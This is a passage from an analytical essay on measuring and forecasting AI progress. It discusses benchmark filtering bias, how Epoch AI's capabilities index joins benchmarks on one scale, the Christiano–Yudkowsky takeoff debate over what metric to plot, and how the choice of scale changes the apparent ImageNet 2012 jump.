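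The record of progress in speech recognition has a gap at about the point where a forecaster would most want data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran public tests in which systems transcribed recorded conversations. According to NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, these tests included telephone conversations in 2002, 2003 and 2004, but covered only recorded meetings from 2005 to 2009.

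Researchers kept using Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations from an earlier NIST test. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, wrote that the word error rate on it had been 14% "just a few years ago" before falling to 8.0%, then 6.6%, then 5.8%. The task was not saturated at 14%, since human transcribers made errors on 5.9% and 5.1% of words in two studies. Microsoft reported in 2017 that its system had reached 5.1%.

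The error rate still had a lot of room to fall, and rapid progress followed, but these numbers don't show how long it had been near 14% or whether it had been falling slowly. NIST also gives no reason for leaving telephone speech out after 2004. It may have moved to meetings because telephone speech had become too easy or because meetings were more useful. This case belongs in the bottom right cell of the table above, as a possible stall with the official measurements missing. It is weaker evidence than the PASCAL VOC slowdown.

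The official NIST telephone speech tests and PASCAL VOC contests both ended shortly before deep networks took over their tasks. NIST ran its last telephone speech test five years before Hinton's summer at Microsoft, and the last VOC contest came the year before R-CNN. The evidence for how smooth progress was during the switch to deep networks therefore has to come from results that researchers published themselves, usually because the results were good.

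The METR and Epoch AI series can't fill either gap, because both start years later.

### New tests made of questions that models fail

Selection also affects which benchmarks enter the record. A question that every model or no model answers correctly doesn't help to compare them. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that the useful questions are therefore concentrated near the limit of what current models can do. Test builders often look for that limit by trying questions on existing models and keeping only those the models get wrong.

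Building a test from questions that a model got wrong can create the appearance of progress. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. It fails about 500 of them, and the test's makers keep only those. The model's answers from that first run score 0% on the new test by construction. On a second run, the unchanged model scores about 50%.

Real questions vary in difficulty, which makes the effect smaller. If a model has a chance p of answering a question correctly, it has a chance 1 − p of failing and so of leaving the question in the test. Its expected score on a second run is

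sum of p(1 − p) ÷ sum of (1 − p)

taken over all the original questions. If half the questions are certain successes and half are certain failures, the second score is 0% and filtering does no harm. If the chances are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the second score is about 33%. Keeping only questions that the model fails five times in a row would lower that to about 14%. In the example where every question has an even chance, though, repeated filtering doesn't help. It leaves fewer questions, and the model still gets half of them right.

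Multiple-choice tests are especially vulnerable to this because a model can answer correctly by luck. A model that guesses at random among four options will miss about 750 of 1,000 questions. If it guesses again on those 750, it will get about 25% of them right.

Running the filtering model again gives it a fair score on the finished test, but comparing that score with other models' scores may still be unfair. In the evenly spread example, the filtering model scores 33% on its second run. A model that is equally good overall but finds different questions hard scores about 50%, because the filter did not target its weaknesses. If that model came out a year later, the difference would look like 17 points of progress on a chart. If both models found the same questions hard, the second would also score 33%, and there would be no false gain. Most pairs of models probably fall between these two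 cases.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, is open to this problem because its makers screened questions against leading models of the time. This makes the first scores less trustworthy, particularly the gain from the models used for screening to the next generation. Comparisons between later models are safer because the questions weren't chosen specifically to defeat them. When Akhtar and colleagues examined the leaderboard, the best model was 11.4 points ahead of the fifth-best, and a filter based on older models is unlikely to account for much of that gap. A newer model that shares training data or methods with one of the screening models could still be at some disadvantage.

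A forecaster can reduce the bias by starting the series with models that came out after the screening. A forecaster can also check whether the test's makers kept a random sample of the questions they rejected. If the earlier models can be rerun, and later models improve on the filtered questions but not on that sample, the apparent gain may come mostly from the filter. Without such a sample, a false early rise can carry over into any combined scale that includes the test.

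## Joining old and new benchmarks on one scale

The usual method for joining short-lived benchmarks into one long series comes from educational testing. When two classes sit different exams, nobody can compare their marks directly, but the marks of a few pupils who sat both would show how much harder one exam was. Ho and colleagues treated AI models as the pupils and benchmarks as the exams.

### One formula for every test

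They gave each model one number, its capability C, and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

σ is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. With a slope of 1, it scores 73% if it is one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three. With a steeper slope, scores climb from low to high over a narrower range of capability.

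Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1, and the old one has a difficulty of 0:

| Model | Old test | New test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | Not tested | 1 |
| Y | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Z | Not tested | 73% | 4 |

Model Y scored 88% on the old test, which gives it a capability of 2. It scored 27% on the new test, which places it one unit below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. Model Z scored 73% on the new test, which places it one unit above that difficulty, so its capability is 4. Nobody gave X and Z the same test, but the scale places them three units apart.

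The real calculation does this for every model and benchmark at once. The 1,324 scores fill about a fifth of the grid of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues took the best result when Epoch AI had several for a model on the same benchmark, and left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They then chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

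The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. Anchoring the scale to other benchmarks gave similar results. On this scale, Claude 2 has a capability of 1.40, GPT-4 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65.

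Epoch AI's *Methodology* instead fixes the current index's scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Going by those two models, one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 points on the index.

The fit uses no release dates or information about training compute. Ho and colleagues estimated capability first and then plotted it against time, so the method doesn't force the scores onto a straight line. If the best models had stalled for two years and then improved sharply, the scale could have shown it, as long as someone was running tests that could detect the change.

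However, the shape of the trend depends on the formula. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size throughout, unlike the Celsius scale, where each degree is the same amount of heating. A unit here is a fixed change in the odds of success on WinoGrande, which needn't be the same amount of progress at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Ho and colleagues also tried a formula in which scores rise in a straight line between 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data about equally well.

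METR's time horizons provide some outside support for the scale. Ho and colleagues compared them with the same models' capabilities on the scale and found that capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. For individual benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison, the median was 62%. Each extra unit of capability corresponded to a time horizon about 40 times as long.

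### When the old test is too easy and the new one too hard

A model of capability 6 should score about 99.75% on a benchmark with difficulty 0 and slope 1. If its recorded score is 99.25% instead, which is two more wrong answers on a 400-question test, the formula gives a capability of about 4.9. That half-point error lowers the estimate by 1.1 units, or two years of progress at the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues found.

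The same half-point error near 50% would move the estimate by 0.02 units, or about two weeks. None of the models in the paper is near 6 on the scale. GPT-5's predicted score on WinoGrande is about 93%, where a half-point error moves the estimate by less than two months. A steeper slope makes the error smaller at any given score, but a test with a steeper slope also reaches its ceiling sooner.

A join between two tests is least reliable when the best models get almost everything right on the old test and almost everything wrong on the new one. Suppose the best model's capability rises from 5 to 7, which is more than three and a half years of progress at the usual rate. Its score rises from 99.3% to 99.9% on the old test, and from 0.1% to 0.7% on a new test with difficulty 12. If each test has 400 questions, that is only two or three more correct answers on each. A few mislabelled questions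 could hide the gain, and a few lucky guesses could produce a similar one when capability hadn't changed.

Ho and colleagues' method is less fragile than this calculation suggests, because it minimises errors in the scores themselves. An error of half a point hardly affects the fit, so a model's estimate comes mostly from benchmarks where its score is far from both the top and the bottom of the scale. If a model has no such scores, the data barely limit how large a jump could have been. The method's penalty for extreme values would then tend to make the estimated jump smaller.

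*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a new version of the index to get better estimates of uncertainty. The new version assumes less noise near 0% and 100%, which gives scores there more influence. Its formula reaches 100% only at infinite capability, so Epoch AI replaces perfect scores with 99.9%. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, 99.9% puts a model about 33 index points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% would put it about 22 points above, a difference equal to roughly nine months of recent progress. Two weeks after the change, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reported that the choice of replacement value affects the results.

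As a partial safeguard, Epoch AI now requires a model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, so every estimate rests on some informative data. However, all four scores can come from the same side of a join.

### Overlap models

Overlap models are tested on both an old and a new benchmark. In the three-model example, Y is the only one. Without Y, adding five units to both Z's capability and the new test's difficulty would leave every predicted score unchanged, so the gap between X and Z could be any size. An error in the new test's estimated difficulty could then hide a real jump in capability or create a false one.

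Even with Y, the join depends on one model's results. If Y had scored 30% on the new test instead of 27%, the estimated capability of Z would fall by about 0.15 units, or three months of progress. The estimates for all later models that took only the new test would fall too.

Determining both the difficulty and the slope of a new test also takes at least two overlap models with different capabilities. They should score well away from 0% and 100% on both the old and new tests, and preferably come from several companies. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tend to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming tasks, and worse on a test that uses images. If Claude models were the only link to a new programming test, the test would look easier than it is, and later models from other companies would look weaker than they are.

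*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes an internal index for which Anthropic combined Epoch AI's public data with results from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. So few results connect the two sets that scores on the internal index are not comparable with the public ones. Most of the benchmarks were also below Claude Mythos Preview's level, which made its score more uncertain.

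Requiring four benchmarks per model strengthens the links between benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues relaxed this rule, most estimates barely changed, but more models had implausibly high or low estimates. The rule also removes systems that could do only one or two things, which is a problem for anyone studying selection.

### New benchmarks and split benchmarks

Ho and colleagues think their scale overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them. Suppose several models with a capability of 2.5 all score about 1% on a new test with a slope of 1. The test's difficulty is then about 7. An estimate of 5 would predict scores of 8%, which clearly doesn't fit the data, while an estimate of 9 would predict 0.15%, which is within one percentage point of the actual scores. An estimate that is too low therefore fits the data much worse than one that is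 too high by the same amount.

This matters when a model first does well on such a test. If the test's estimated difficulty is two units too high and the model's other scores are all near the ceiling, the model will look about two units too capable. Later results may correct the error, since each update recalculates the whole scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that a model's score can shift even when its own data have not changed. A forecaster should therefore save a dated copy of any index before using it, and treat a jump that appears mainly on new tests as provisional.

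Splitting a benchmark in two also changes the result. The fit uses one average score per benchmark, so two halves of the same test count twice as much as the whole. Suppose a model's estimated capability is 2.0 based on one benchmark and 3.0 based on another, and the two have equal influence. The combined estimate is about 2.5. Splitting the second benchmark into two similar halves raises the combined estimate to about 2.7, a difference of nearly four months of progress, even though the model's answers are the same. Splitting could also give a model with three scores the fourth it needs to enter the dataset.

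### Is there one ability to measure?

The formula assumes that a single number describes everything a model can do. If so, models that do well on one benchmark should do well on the others, and they usually do. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

Some of this agreement comes from time alone. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so scores on two unrelated skills would still correlate in a dataset that covers several years. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to separate the two explanations. His dataset covers 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, with many scores missing. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation among models.

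Nineteen models had scores on all five of Krakauer's core tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One component accounted for 90% of the variation in these scores. After Krakauer removed each test's trend over time, one component still accounted for 77% of the remaining variation. This is good evidence that a common ability underlies the scores of models of similar age.

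He also found that the common component weakened over time. These results use the four tests other than science:

| Period | Models | Share of variation in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that companies began to specialise and that reasoning models opened up a second dimension of ability. The table supports this only weakly. He shuffled the scores to see what unrelated tests would produce. With seven models, the first component reached 64% about one time in 20, and it would do so more often with only four. His method could not test the last period, and it did not confirm a second component in any analysis where he could apply it. The earlier fall from 92% to 80% could be partly due to the different lengths of the periods. The first lasted 13 months and the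 second only six, so the first includes more of the general improvement that makes all scores rise together.

He also reports that most correlations between tests turn negative once he removes the first component, and interprets this as a sign of trade-offs between skills. But when five tests contribute almost equally to a component, removing it forces what remains of their scores to add up to about zero. The average correlation should then be about −0.25 even without trade-offs, and Krakauer found −0.24. Some individual correlations may still be meaningful, such as the strong negative one between school arithmetic and graduate-level science.

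Differences between skills are easier to see in individual models' scores. Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a page listing its analyst's work, puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the general index, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. The six-point gap between mathematics and software engineering corresponds to about five months of recent progress.

The mix of benchmarks therefore affects how large a driver switch looks. Suppose a new driver raises mathematical ability by two units and nothing else. An index that gives mathematics half its weight would rise by about one unit, and one that gives it a quarter by about half a unit. "General" capability also covers only what the index includes. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* says that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate index for that field.

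### Linking single questions

One way around the splitting problem is to join tests question by question, so that each question counts once wherever it appears. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses this approach, with separate scales for science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The chance that a model with capability θ answers a question correctly is

c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

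where b is the question's difficulty, a is its slope and c is the chance of guessing correctly (25% for a question with four options). The researchers first estimated a and b from all the models' answers. They then held those values fixed while measuring each half-year's models, which keeps models from different periods on the same scale. They could also set aside the questions that every leading model answers correctly and keep the harder ones from the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues would have needed question-level results to do this, and many benchmarks don't have them available.

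The main experiment tested whether an easy test can still reveal differences between strong models. The researchers called a question saturated if the three best models from the previous half-year had all answered it correctly. They gave an AI judge pairs of correct solutions to these questions and asked which came from the more capable model. They then used the judge's answers to predict how well 16 newer models would do on the harder questions. The average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average capability of the earlier ones. When each domain was analyzed separately, the improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

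If this worked reliably, it could repair joins where models score near the old test's maximum. But it failed when reasoning models arrived. In mathematics, judging calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated five reasoning models from early 2025 by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The average squared error was 6.20 for those models and 0.24 for three models without reasoning from the same period. Removing the written reasoning from the solutions roughly halved the error but left it far larger than for the other models. The judging was calibrated on how capable models' solutions looked under one driver of progress, and that calibration was no longer accurate under the next.

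The fixed question difficulties could have a similar weakness. A driver switch may make long calculations much easier without helping with obscure facts, and a single difficulty per question then has to be a compromise between older and newer models. The question-level scale did register a large change, though. In mathematics, the best model in the sample gained 0.7 units between the first and second halves of 2024, then 1.5 units in the next half-year. (The sample omits OpenAI's o1, so the change appears later than it happened.)

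### How far back a chain can reach

Ho and colleagues' oldest benchmark dates from 2016 and their oldest models from 2019, but only a handful of their models predate 2023. Their main results exclude these early models. Including them adds about 100 scores and lowers the estimated pace from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. It also makes the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 look considerably larger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, the opposite of what many users felt. Ho and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the early data are sparse.

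Even with more old scores, the chain is hard to extend back past 2018, because overlap models have to take several different tests and most earlier systems could do only one task. For example, a program that reads handwritten digits can't answer a question about chemistry.

Giving today's models the old tests would not solve this, because a scale built around a single general ability cannot sensibly place a specialist. LeNet-5, the 1998 network from the handwriting results, read 99.2% of its test digits correctly. If a modern general-purpose model got the same score, the formula would give both systems the same capability based on that test.

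Methods from before and after the 2012 switch can be compared within a single task. Girshick and colleagues ran R-CNN on the same 2010 images as earlier object detectors, so the scores can be compared without joining benchmarks. To cover more tasks, researchers could treat a learning method as the test-taker and retrain it for each task, as they did when they compared support vector machines with neural networks on many datasets. The scores would then measure how well the methods learn. From about 2018, however, the test-taker would be a trained model that people use for many tasks without retraining, so its scores would not mean the same thing.

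Expert systems can't usefully be placed on the same scale as language models. XCON configured VAX computers and Mycin diagnosed blood infections, so they had no task in common with each other, let alone with a language model. Researchers could recreate old VAX orders and give them to a modern model, but that would compare the two systems on only one task. On a broad set of tests, every expert system would score close to zero, so a chart of the scores would be flat for decades, however much those systems had improved at their own jobs.

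A chart-maker therefore can't rely on overlap models to support a claim of steady progress in general capability since the era of hand-written rules. They have to use some other measure, such as training compute, or connect different tasks by their own judgement.

### Testing a published index

According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, which describes a version with 41 benchmarks, the code for the index is public, so a reader can remove a benchmark and run the fit again. Ho and colleagues did this with 100 random selections of benchmarks and found a median pace of 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. No single benchmark is therefore likely to be responsible for the trend. However, random removal is a mild test because the remaining benchmarks usually preserve most of the links. Removing a whole group at once is more revealing, such as all the mathematics tests, or every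 test whose makers screened its questions against existing models.

Developers may train for the benchmarks they publicise, or publish only their best results. Among benchmarks from 2024 onwards, Ho and colleagues found that estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on those that leading developers had reported than on the others. This difference is equivalent to less than three months of progress and could be due to chance.

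A reader can count overlap models by listing the benchmarks by date and noting how many models took both tests in each pair of older and newer benchmarks. Only models that scored between about 10% and 90% on both should count. For its study of correlations, Epoch AI required every pair of benchmarks to share at least five models, which is a sensible minimum here too. Epoch AI also plots the actual scores with each benchmark's fitted curve. If nearly all the points lie on the flat top or bottom of the curve, the benchmark does little to link old and new tests on one scale.

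The last check is to widen the errors at each join. Published intervals are too narrow for this purpose, because they assume that the formula is right and that one ability is enough. They also measure each model's position relative to the two anchor models, which have no uncertainty by definition. A rough estimate of the error in a join is

√{[(m / (α₁p₁(1 − p₁)))² + (m / (α₂p₂(1 − p₂)))²] / k}

where p₁ and p₂ are the overlap models' typical scores on the two tests, α₁ and α₂ are the slopes, k is the number of overlap models and m is the typical gap between predicted and actual scores. In Ho and colleagues' fit, m was about 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

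For model Y, with 88% and 27% on two tests of slope 1, this gives an error of about 1.1 units, or two years of progress. With 25 overlap models like Y, the error falls to 0.2 units, or about five months. It falls less if the models share strengths, because their errors don't cancel out. Steeper tests reduce the error in proportion to their slope, which on the paper's scale would be about 2 for WeirdML and about 5 for ARC-AGI.

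Errors also build up when a series depends on several joins in a row. Three joins with an error of five months each add up to an error of about nine months if the errors are independent, and 15 months if they are all in the same direction. Ho and colleagues' benchmarks have many links between them, so errors build up less in their series than in a simple chain. But even with 25 overlap models like Y, an apparent jump of less than about nine months at a single join could easily be an error in the join.

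## Checking whether the metric was chosen in hindsight

Even when many models link its benchmarks, a series may look smooth because somebody tried several measures and published the one that gave the smoothest line. This can happen even when the chart-maker is honest, because someone has to choose the measure and the scale of the vertical axis, and usually does so after seeing the results.

The best-known argument over this is between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They debated "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from modest influence to transforming the world. Much of the debate was about what to plot.

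### Christiano's premises and Yudkowsky's replies

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that takeoff will probably be a continuous acceleration. His first premise is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. In a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky largely granted this premise but thought it proved little, because in hindsight one can always find some part of the process that was continuous. For example, an hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, there was a pile that was almost critical. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but those weren't slower aeroplanes. The premise is useful to a forecaster only if it also specifies how much earlier the weaker version arrives and how much it can do.

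Yudkowsky rejected outright the second premise, that the slightly worse AI would have nearly as much effect on economic growth and military power. He argued that a system with 95% of the necessary ideas may have far less than 95% of the effect, or even 10% of it. One of his examples is Bitcoin, which had no predecessor a year earlier with most of the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions. Another is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which added little to existing AI techniques but still broke the trend in playing strength.

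Christiano replied that computer Go had moved from individual programmers to a large laboratory. He expected a reasonable formula relating playing strength to research spending to be roughly right, and estimated the jump at a few years of progress. He admitted that he didn't know the history in much detail. His answer measures progress against spending instead of time. If progress is smooth per dollar but spending suddenly rises, performance still jumps over time, so a forecaster who needs dates would have to predict spending too.

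The third premise is about which measures should improve smoothly. Christiano thinks the measures that people are trying to improve will usually rise gradually, while others can change abruptly. He uses this to explain why humans so quickly outstripped chimpanzees. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a few simple changes could make a huge difference to both. AI developers, by contrast, will be working directly on usefulness, so they should find such changes early.

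Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. Knowing that evolution was optimizing for something else doesn't tell us what the curve looks like when people optimize for the right thing. The human case also shows that small changes in design can sometimes bring a very wide range of new abilities.

Christiano's argument suggests checking whether anyone was trying to improve a chart's measure at the time. ImageNet competitors were trying to reduce their error rates. Nobody building a language model in 2020 was trying to lengthen METR's time horizon, which METR devised in 2025 and applied to earlier models. The argument therefore gives less reason to expect a smooth curve for time horizon, except to the extent that developers were already working on similar tasks.

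The last premise, more prominent in the 2021 exchanges, is that valuable problems attract many people and crowded fields advance in small steps. Yudkowsky answered that important inventions often come from just outside the crowded area. In 1903, many people were spending money on vehicles, but few on anything like the Wright Flyer.

Christiano named a measure in advance. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%, compared with about 3% today. Yudkowsky objected that regulation and slow adoption could keep output on its usual trend until very late, whatever was happening to the technology. So even a measure chosen in advance, with an obvious meaning, may miss the change that matters.

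### What belongs on the vertical axis?

When Christiano proposed comparing the AI systems of 2021 with those of 2022 to measure the pace of progress, Yudkowsky asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" He had a rough feeling that progress had been faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, but couldn't say what he would measure to show it. Christiano suggested tracking how much computation a given task requires, or the quality of results or revenue that a fixed amount of resources produces. For Go, he would use Elo ratings, which estimate playing strength from wins and losses. Yudkowsky thought the computation required for a task would be interesting to measure but wasn't obviously relevant to anything important.

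GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, made the disagreement more concrete. According to Astral Codex Ten, a commenter named Matthew Barnett plotted language models' perplexity on a standard collection of text called the Penn Treebank. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing at random among 20 words. On this measure, GPT-3 mostly continued the existing trend, and Barnett put its lead at one or two years of ordinary progress.

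Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, replied that GPT-3 was important because it could do things earlier models couldn't, not because of its perplexity, and that nobody had known in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity. Yudkowsky compared the gradualist argument to a shell game, in which people point to a smooth underlying trend and then expect the visible effects to be smooth too. Christiano said he was happy to make predictions about jobs, revenue or any benchmark then in use, and was sceptical of an objection that came with no alternative measure.

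I find Yudkowsky's point persuasive for perplexity but not for measures in general, because people can study how a smooth measure relates to a practical effect. Google's researchers reported in 2020 that, across versions of their chatbot Meena, human ratings of how sensible and specific its answers were rose almost linearly as perplexity fell. A forecaster could have used that link for chatbots, but nobody had a similar one for programming or for learning a task from a few examples, so the perplexity trend was little help in forecasting those.

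A curve can also stay smooth through an important change in what drives progress. In a later conversation, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Christiano thought its arrival was barely visible on a graph of translation quality over time. Yudkowsky compared it to an older technique for training deep networks, and said nobody could reproduce modern results with only earlier methods. Both can be right if progress would have slowed without the new method.

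### Can any break be excused afterwards?

If a jump is dismissed whenever the field turns out to have been small, almost no evidence could count against gradualism. Yudkowsky made this objection about EfficientZero, a 2021 program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play. Its average score was 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous best.

Yudkowsky thought that ratio was meaningless as a measure of progress and wanted to know how many frames an older method would need to reach the same performance. Christiano agreed that frames were the natural unit. Gwern estimated that the more efficient version of MuZero, DeepMind's earlier game-playing program, would need about four times as many frames. Christiano guessed that MuZero had been a twofold improvement on the year before, and that there had been a fourfold improvement the year before that.

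These are ratios, so the jump formula needs logarithms. The two earlier years together improved efficiency eightfold, or by a factor of about 2.8 a year:

jump = (log 4 − log 2.8) ÷ log 2.8 ≈ 0.3 years

If only the most recent year counts as the earlier trend, the jump is one year. If EfficientZero had been ten times as efficient, as Yudkowsky suggested it might be, the two figures would be 1.2 and 2.3 years. Christiano thought the true factor was probably above four. He also pointed out that MuZero hadn't held the record on this test, since a smaller academic group had a better method. Comparing a new system with a famous predecessor instead of the best one makes a jump look bigger.

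Yudkowsky thought that Christiano had to "defy or excuse" the result. The excuse was that few people had worked on the problem, and Yudkowsky thought it would apply equally well to the neglected area that one day produces transformative AI. Christiano answered that his view assigns probabilities and rules nothing out, and that big jumps become less likely as more people work on a measure. If DeepMind had made a comparable effort and failed, he would have given a new project of similar size a 10–20% chance of large progress. An event with a 10% chance is weak evidence against his view unless the rival view gave it a higher probability, and the rival view must also lose credit for every time nothing dramatic happened.

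He said a big practical application would seriously challenge his view if it came from a clever idea in an uncrowded field. For example, he would be really surprised if the Atari work proved crucial to making robots work. He added that one would need numbers for "big" and "crowded".

A gradualist can choose the boundary of a field after seeing the result. In 1903, for example, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. A forecaster can prevent this by writing down, before the results come in, the boundary of the field, the number of people in it and the size of jump that would count as a surprise.

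Yudkowsky's position has a similar weakness, because it rules out very little before the end. Christiano complained that someone who says events proved him right ought to have predicted something. Astral Codex Ten reports that the two eventually found a question to bet on, which was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it about an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast made this result at least twice as likely as Christiano's did, which is modest evidence for Yudkowsky. It is evidence about the speed of progress more than its shape, since a steep but smooth curve could also have reached gold by then.

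### Any rising curve can be made straight

Yudkowsky's suspicion has an exact mathematical version. Let f(t) be the best score at time t, and suppose f is continuous and always rising. Each score s then belongs to exactly one date, f⁻¹(s). Place every score on the vertical axis at a height equal to the date on which the field reached it. The height of the curve at time t is then

f⁻¹(f(t)) = t

which is a straight line, whatever f looked like at the start. The same trick works for any finite set of rising points. It can't straighten a truly flat stretch, because one score can't sit at two heights, but it can squeeze a sudden leap down to nothing.

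So a straight line isn't evidence about progress until somebody justifies the scale. It becomes more informative when the same scale straightens two series. Suppose the scale above also turns a second series, h(t), into the line a + bt. Then h(t) must equal f(a + bt), so the second series has the same shape as the first, only shifted or stretched in time. Most pairs of curves aren't related in this way. If a chart-maker chooses a scale using one company's models and it also straightens the series for another company's models, that is evidence, though it is weaker if the two companies adopted the same methods at the same time.

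### ImageNet on four scales

The switch to deep networks in 2012 shows how much the scale can matter. In the main ImageNet task, a system gets five guesses at what an image shows, and its top-5 error is the share of images for which all five are wrong. The winning entries had errors of 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012, when AlexNet won.

In percentage points, the earlier gain was 2.4 a year. The trend would have reached 23.4% in 2012, so AlexNet was 7.0 points ahead:

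7.0 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 2.9 years

Log-odds are a common alternative to percentages because they stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. For an error rate e, the log-odds are ln(e/(1 − e)), which gives −0.935, −1.056 and −1.629 for the three years. The earlier improvement was 0.122 a year, and AlexNet finished 0.451 ahead of that trend, equal to about 3.7 years of progress at the earlier rate.

Two other scales are just as easy to defend. One is the logarithm of the error rate, on which halving the error always counts as the same amount of progress. The other is the number of images per mistake, which rose from 3.5 to 3.9 and then 6.1. The table also includes the winning errors from 2013 and 2014, 11.7% and 6.7%, to compare the later pace with the earlier one. Its last column extends the 2010–2011 trend until the error reaches 5.1%, roughly that of a trained person on the same task.

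| Scale | Jump in 2012 | Yearly gain in 2012–2014 compared with 2010–2011 | Forecast date for 5.1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 2.9 years | 2.0 times | 2020 |
| Log-odds | 3.7 years | 4.1 times | 2026 |
| Logarithm of error | 4.1 years | 5.0 times | 2029 |
| Images per mistake | 5.7 years | 13 times | 2059 |

All four scales show a jump in 2012 and faster progress afterwards, so those two findings are fairly safe. The size of the slope change depends on the scale, ranging from 2 to 13 times, so it isn't a reliable finding. The forecasts differ even more. All of them were too late, because Microsoft's researchers got below 5.1% in 2015. A forecast using percentage points would have been about five years late, and one using images per mistake would have been more than forty years late.

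Plotting the error rate raised to the power 7.6 also makes the jump disappear, because the results from 2010, 2011 and 2012 then lie on a straight line. Nobody would propose that scale without having seen the numbers, which is a good reason to reject it.

The size of the jump, however, depends less on the scale than on the earlier trend, which is based on only two results, too few to show whether 2011 was a typical year. If the 2011 winner's error had been one percentage point lower, the earlier gain would have been 3.4 points a year and the jump only 1.5 years. If it had been one point higher, the jump would have been 6.4 years. The choice of entry also matters slightly. AlexNet's team submitted another version, trained with extra images, that had an error of 15.3%. Using that version raises the jump to 3.4 years when progress is measured in percentage points.

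### Twenty metrics and one straight line

A chart-maker can also keep the scale fixed and look for a better metric. Suppose there are 20 candidates, and each has a 10% chance of looking straight purely by luck. If they are independent, the chance that at least one looks straight is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

AI metrics are far from independent, which lowers the figure. If the 20 metrics form five groups of four, and all four in a group always look straight or crooked together, there are only five independent chances and the figure falls to 41%. If all 20 move together, it falls to 10%. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair in a standard bell-curve model, it is about 52%.

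When metrics are correlated, it is harder to find one straight line by searching, but several straight lines are also weaker evidence. With 20 independent metrics, at least five will look straight by luck only about 4% of the time. In the example with five groups, this happens 8% of the time, because only two groups need to look straight by luck. Twenty benchmarks that share question styles and subjects may amount to three or four independent pieces of evidence.

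The search also affects how much a straight line should change a forecaster's mind. Suppose each metric has a 60% chance of looking straight if progress is steady, and a 10% chance of looking straight by luck if it isn't. A straight line on a metric named in advance is then useful evidence, because it is six times as likely under steady progress as by luck. But the best of 20 independent metrics will almost certainly look straight under steady progress, and will look straight 88% of the time by luck. That ratio is only about 1.1, so the chart is nearly worthless as evidence of steady progress, even though it may look exactly like the chart of a metric named in advance.

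### Abilities that were sudden on one metric

In 2022 many researchers believed that language models gained some abilities suddenly as they grew. Small models scored near zero on tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, while somewhat larger ones did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness often came from the metric.

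A simple example illustrates their explanation. Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

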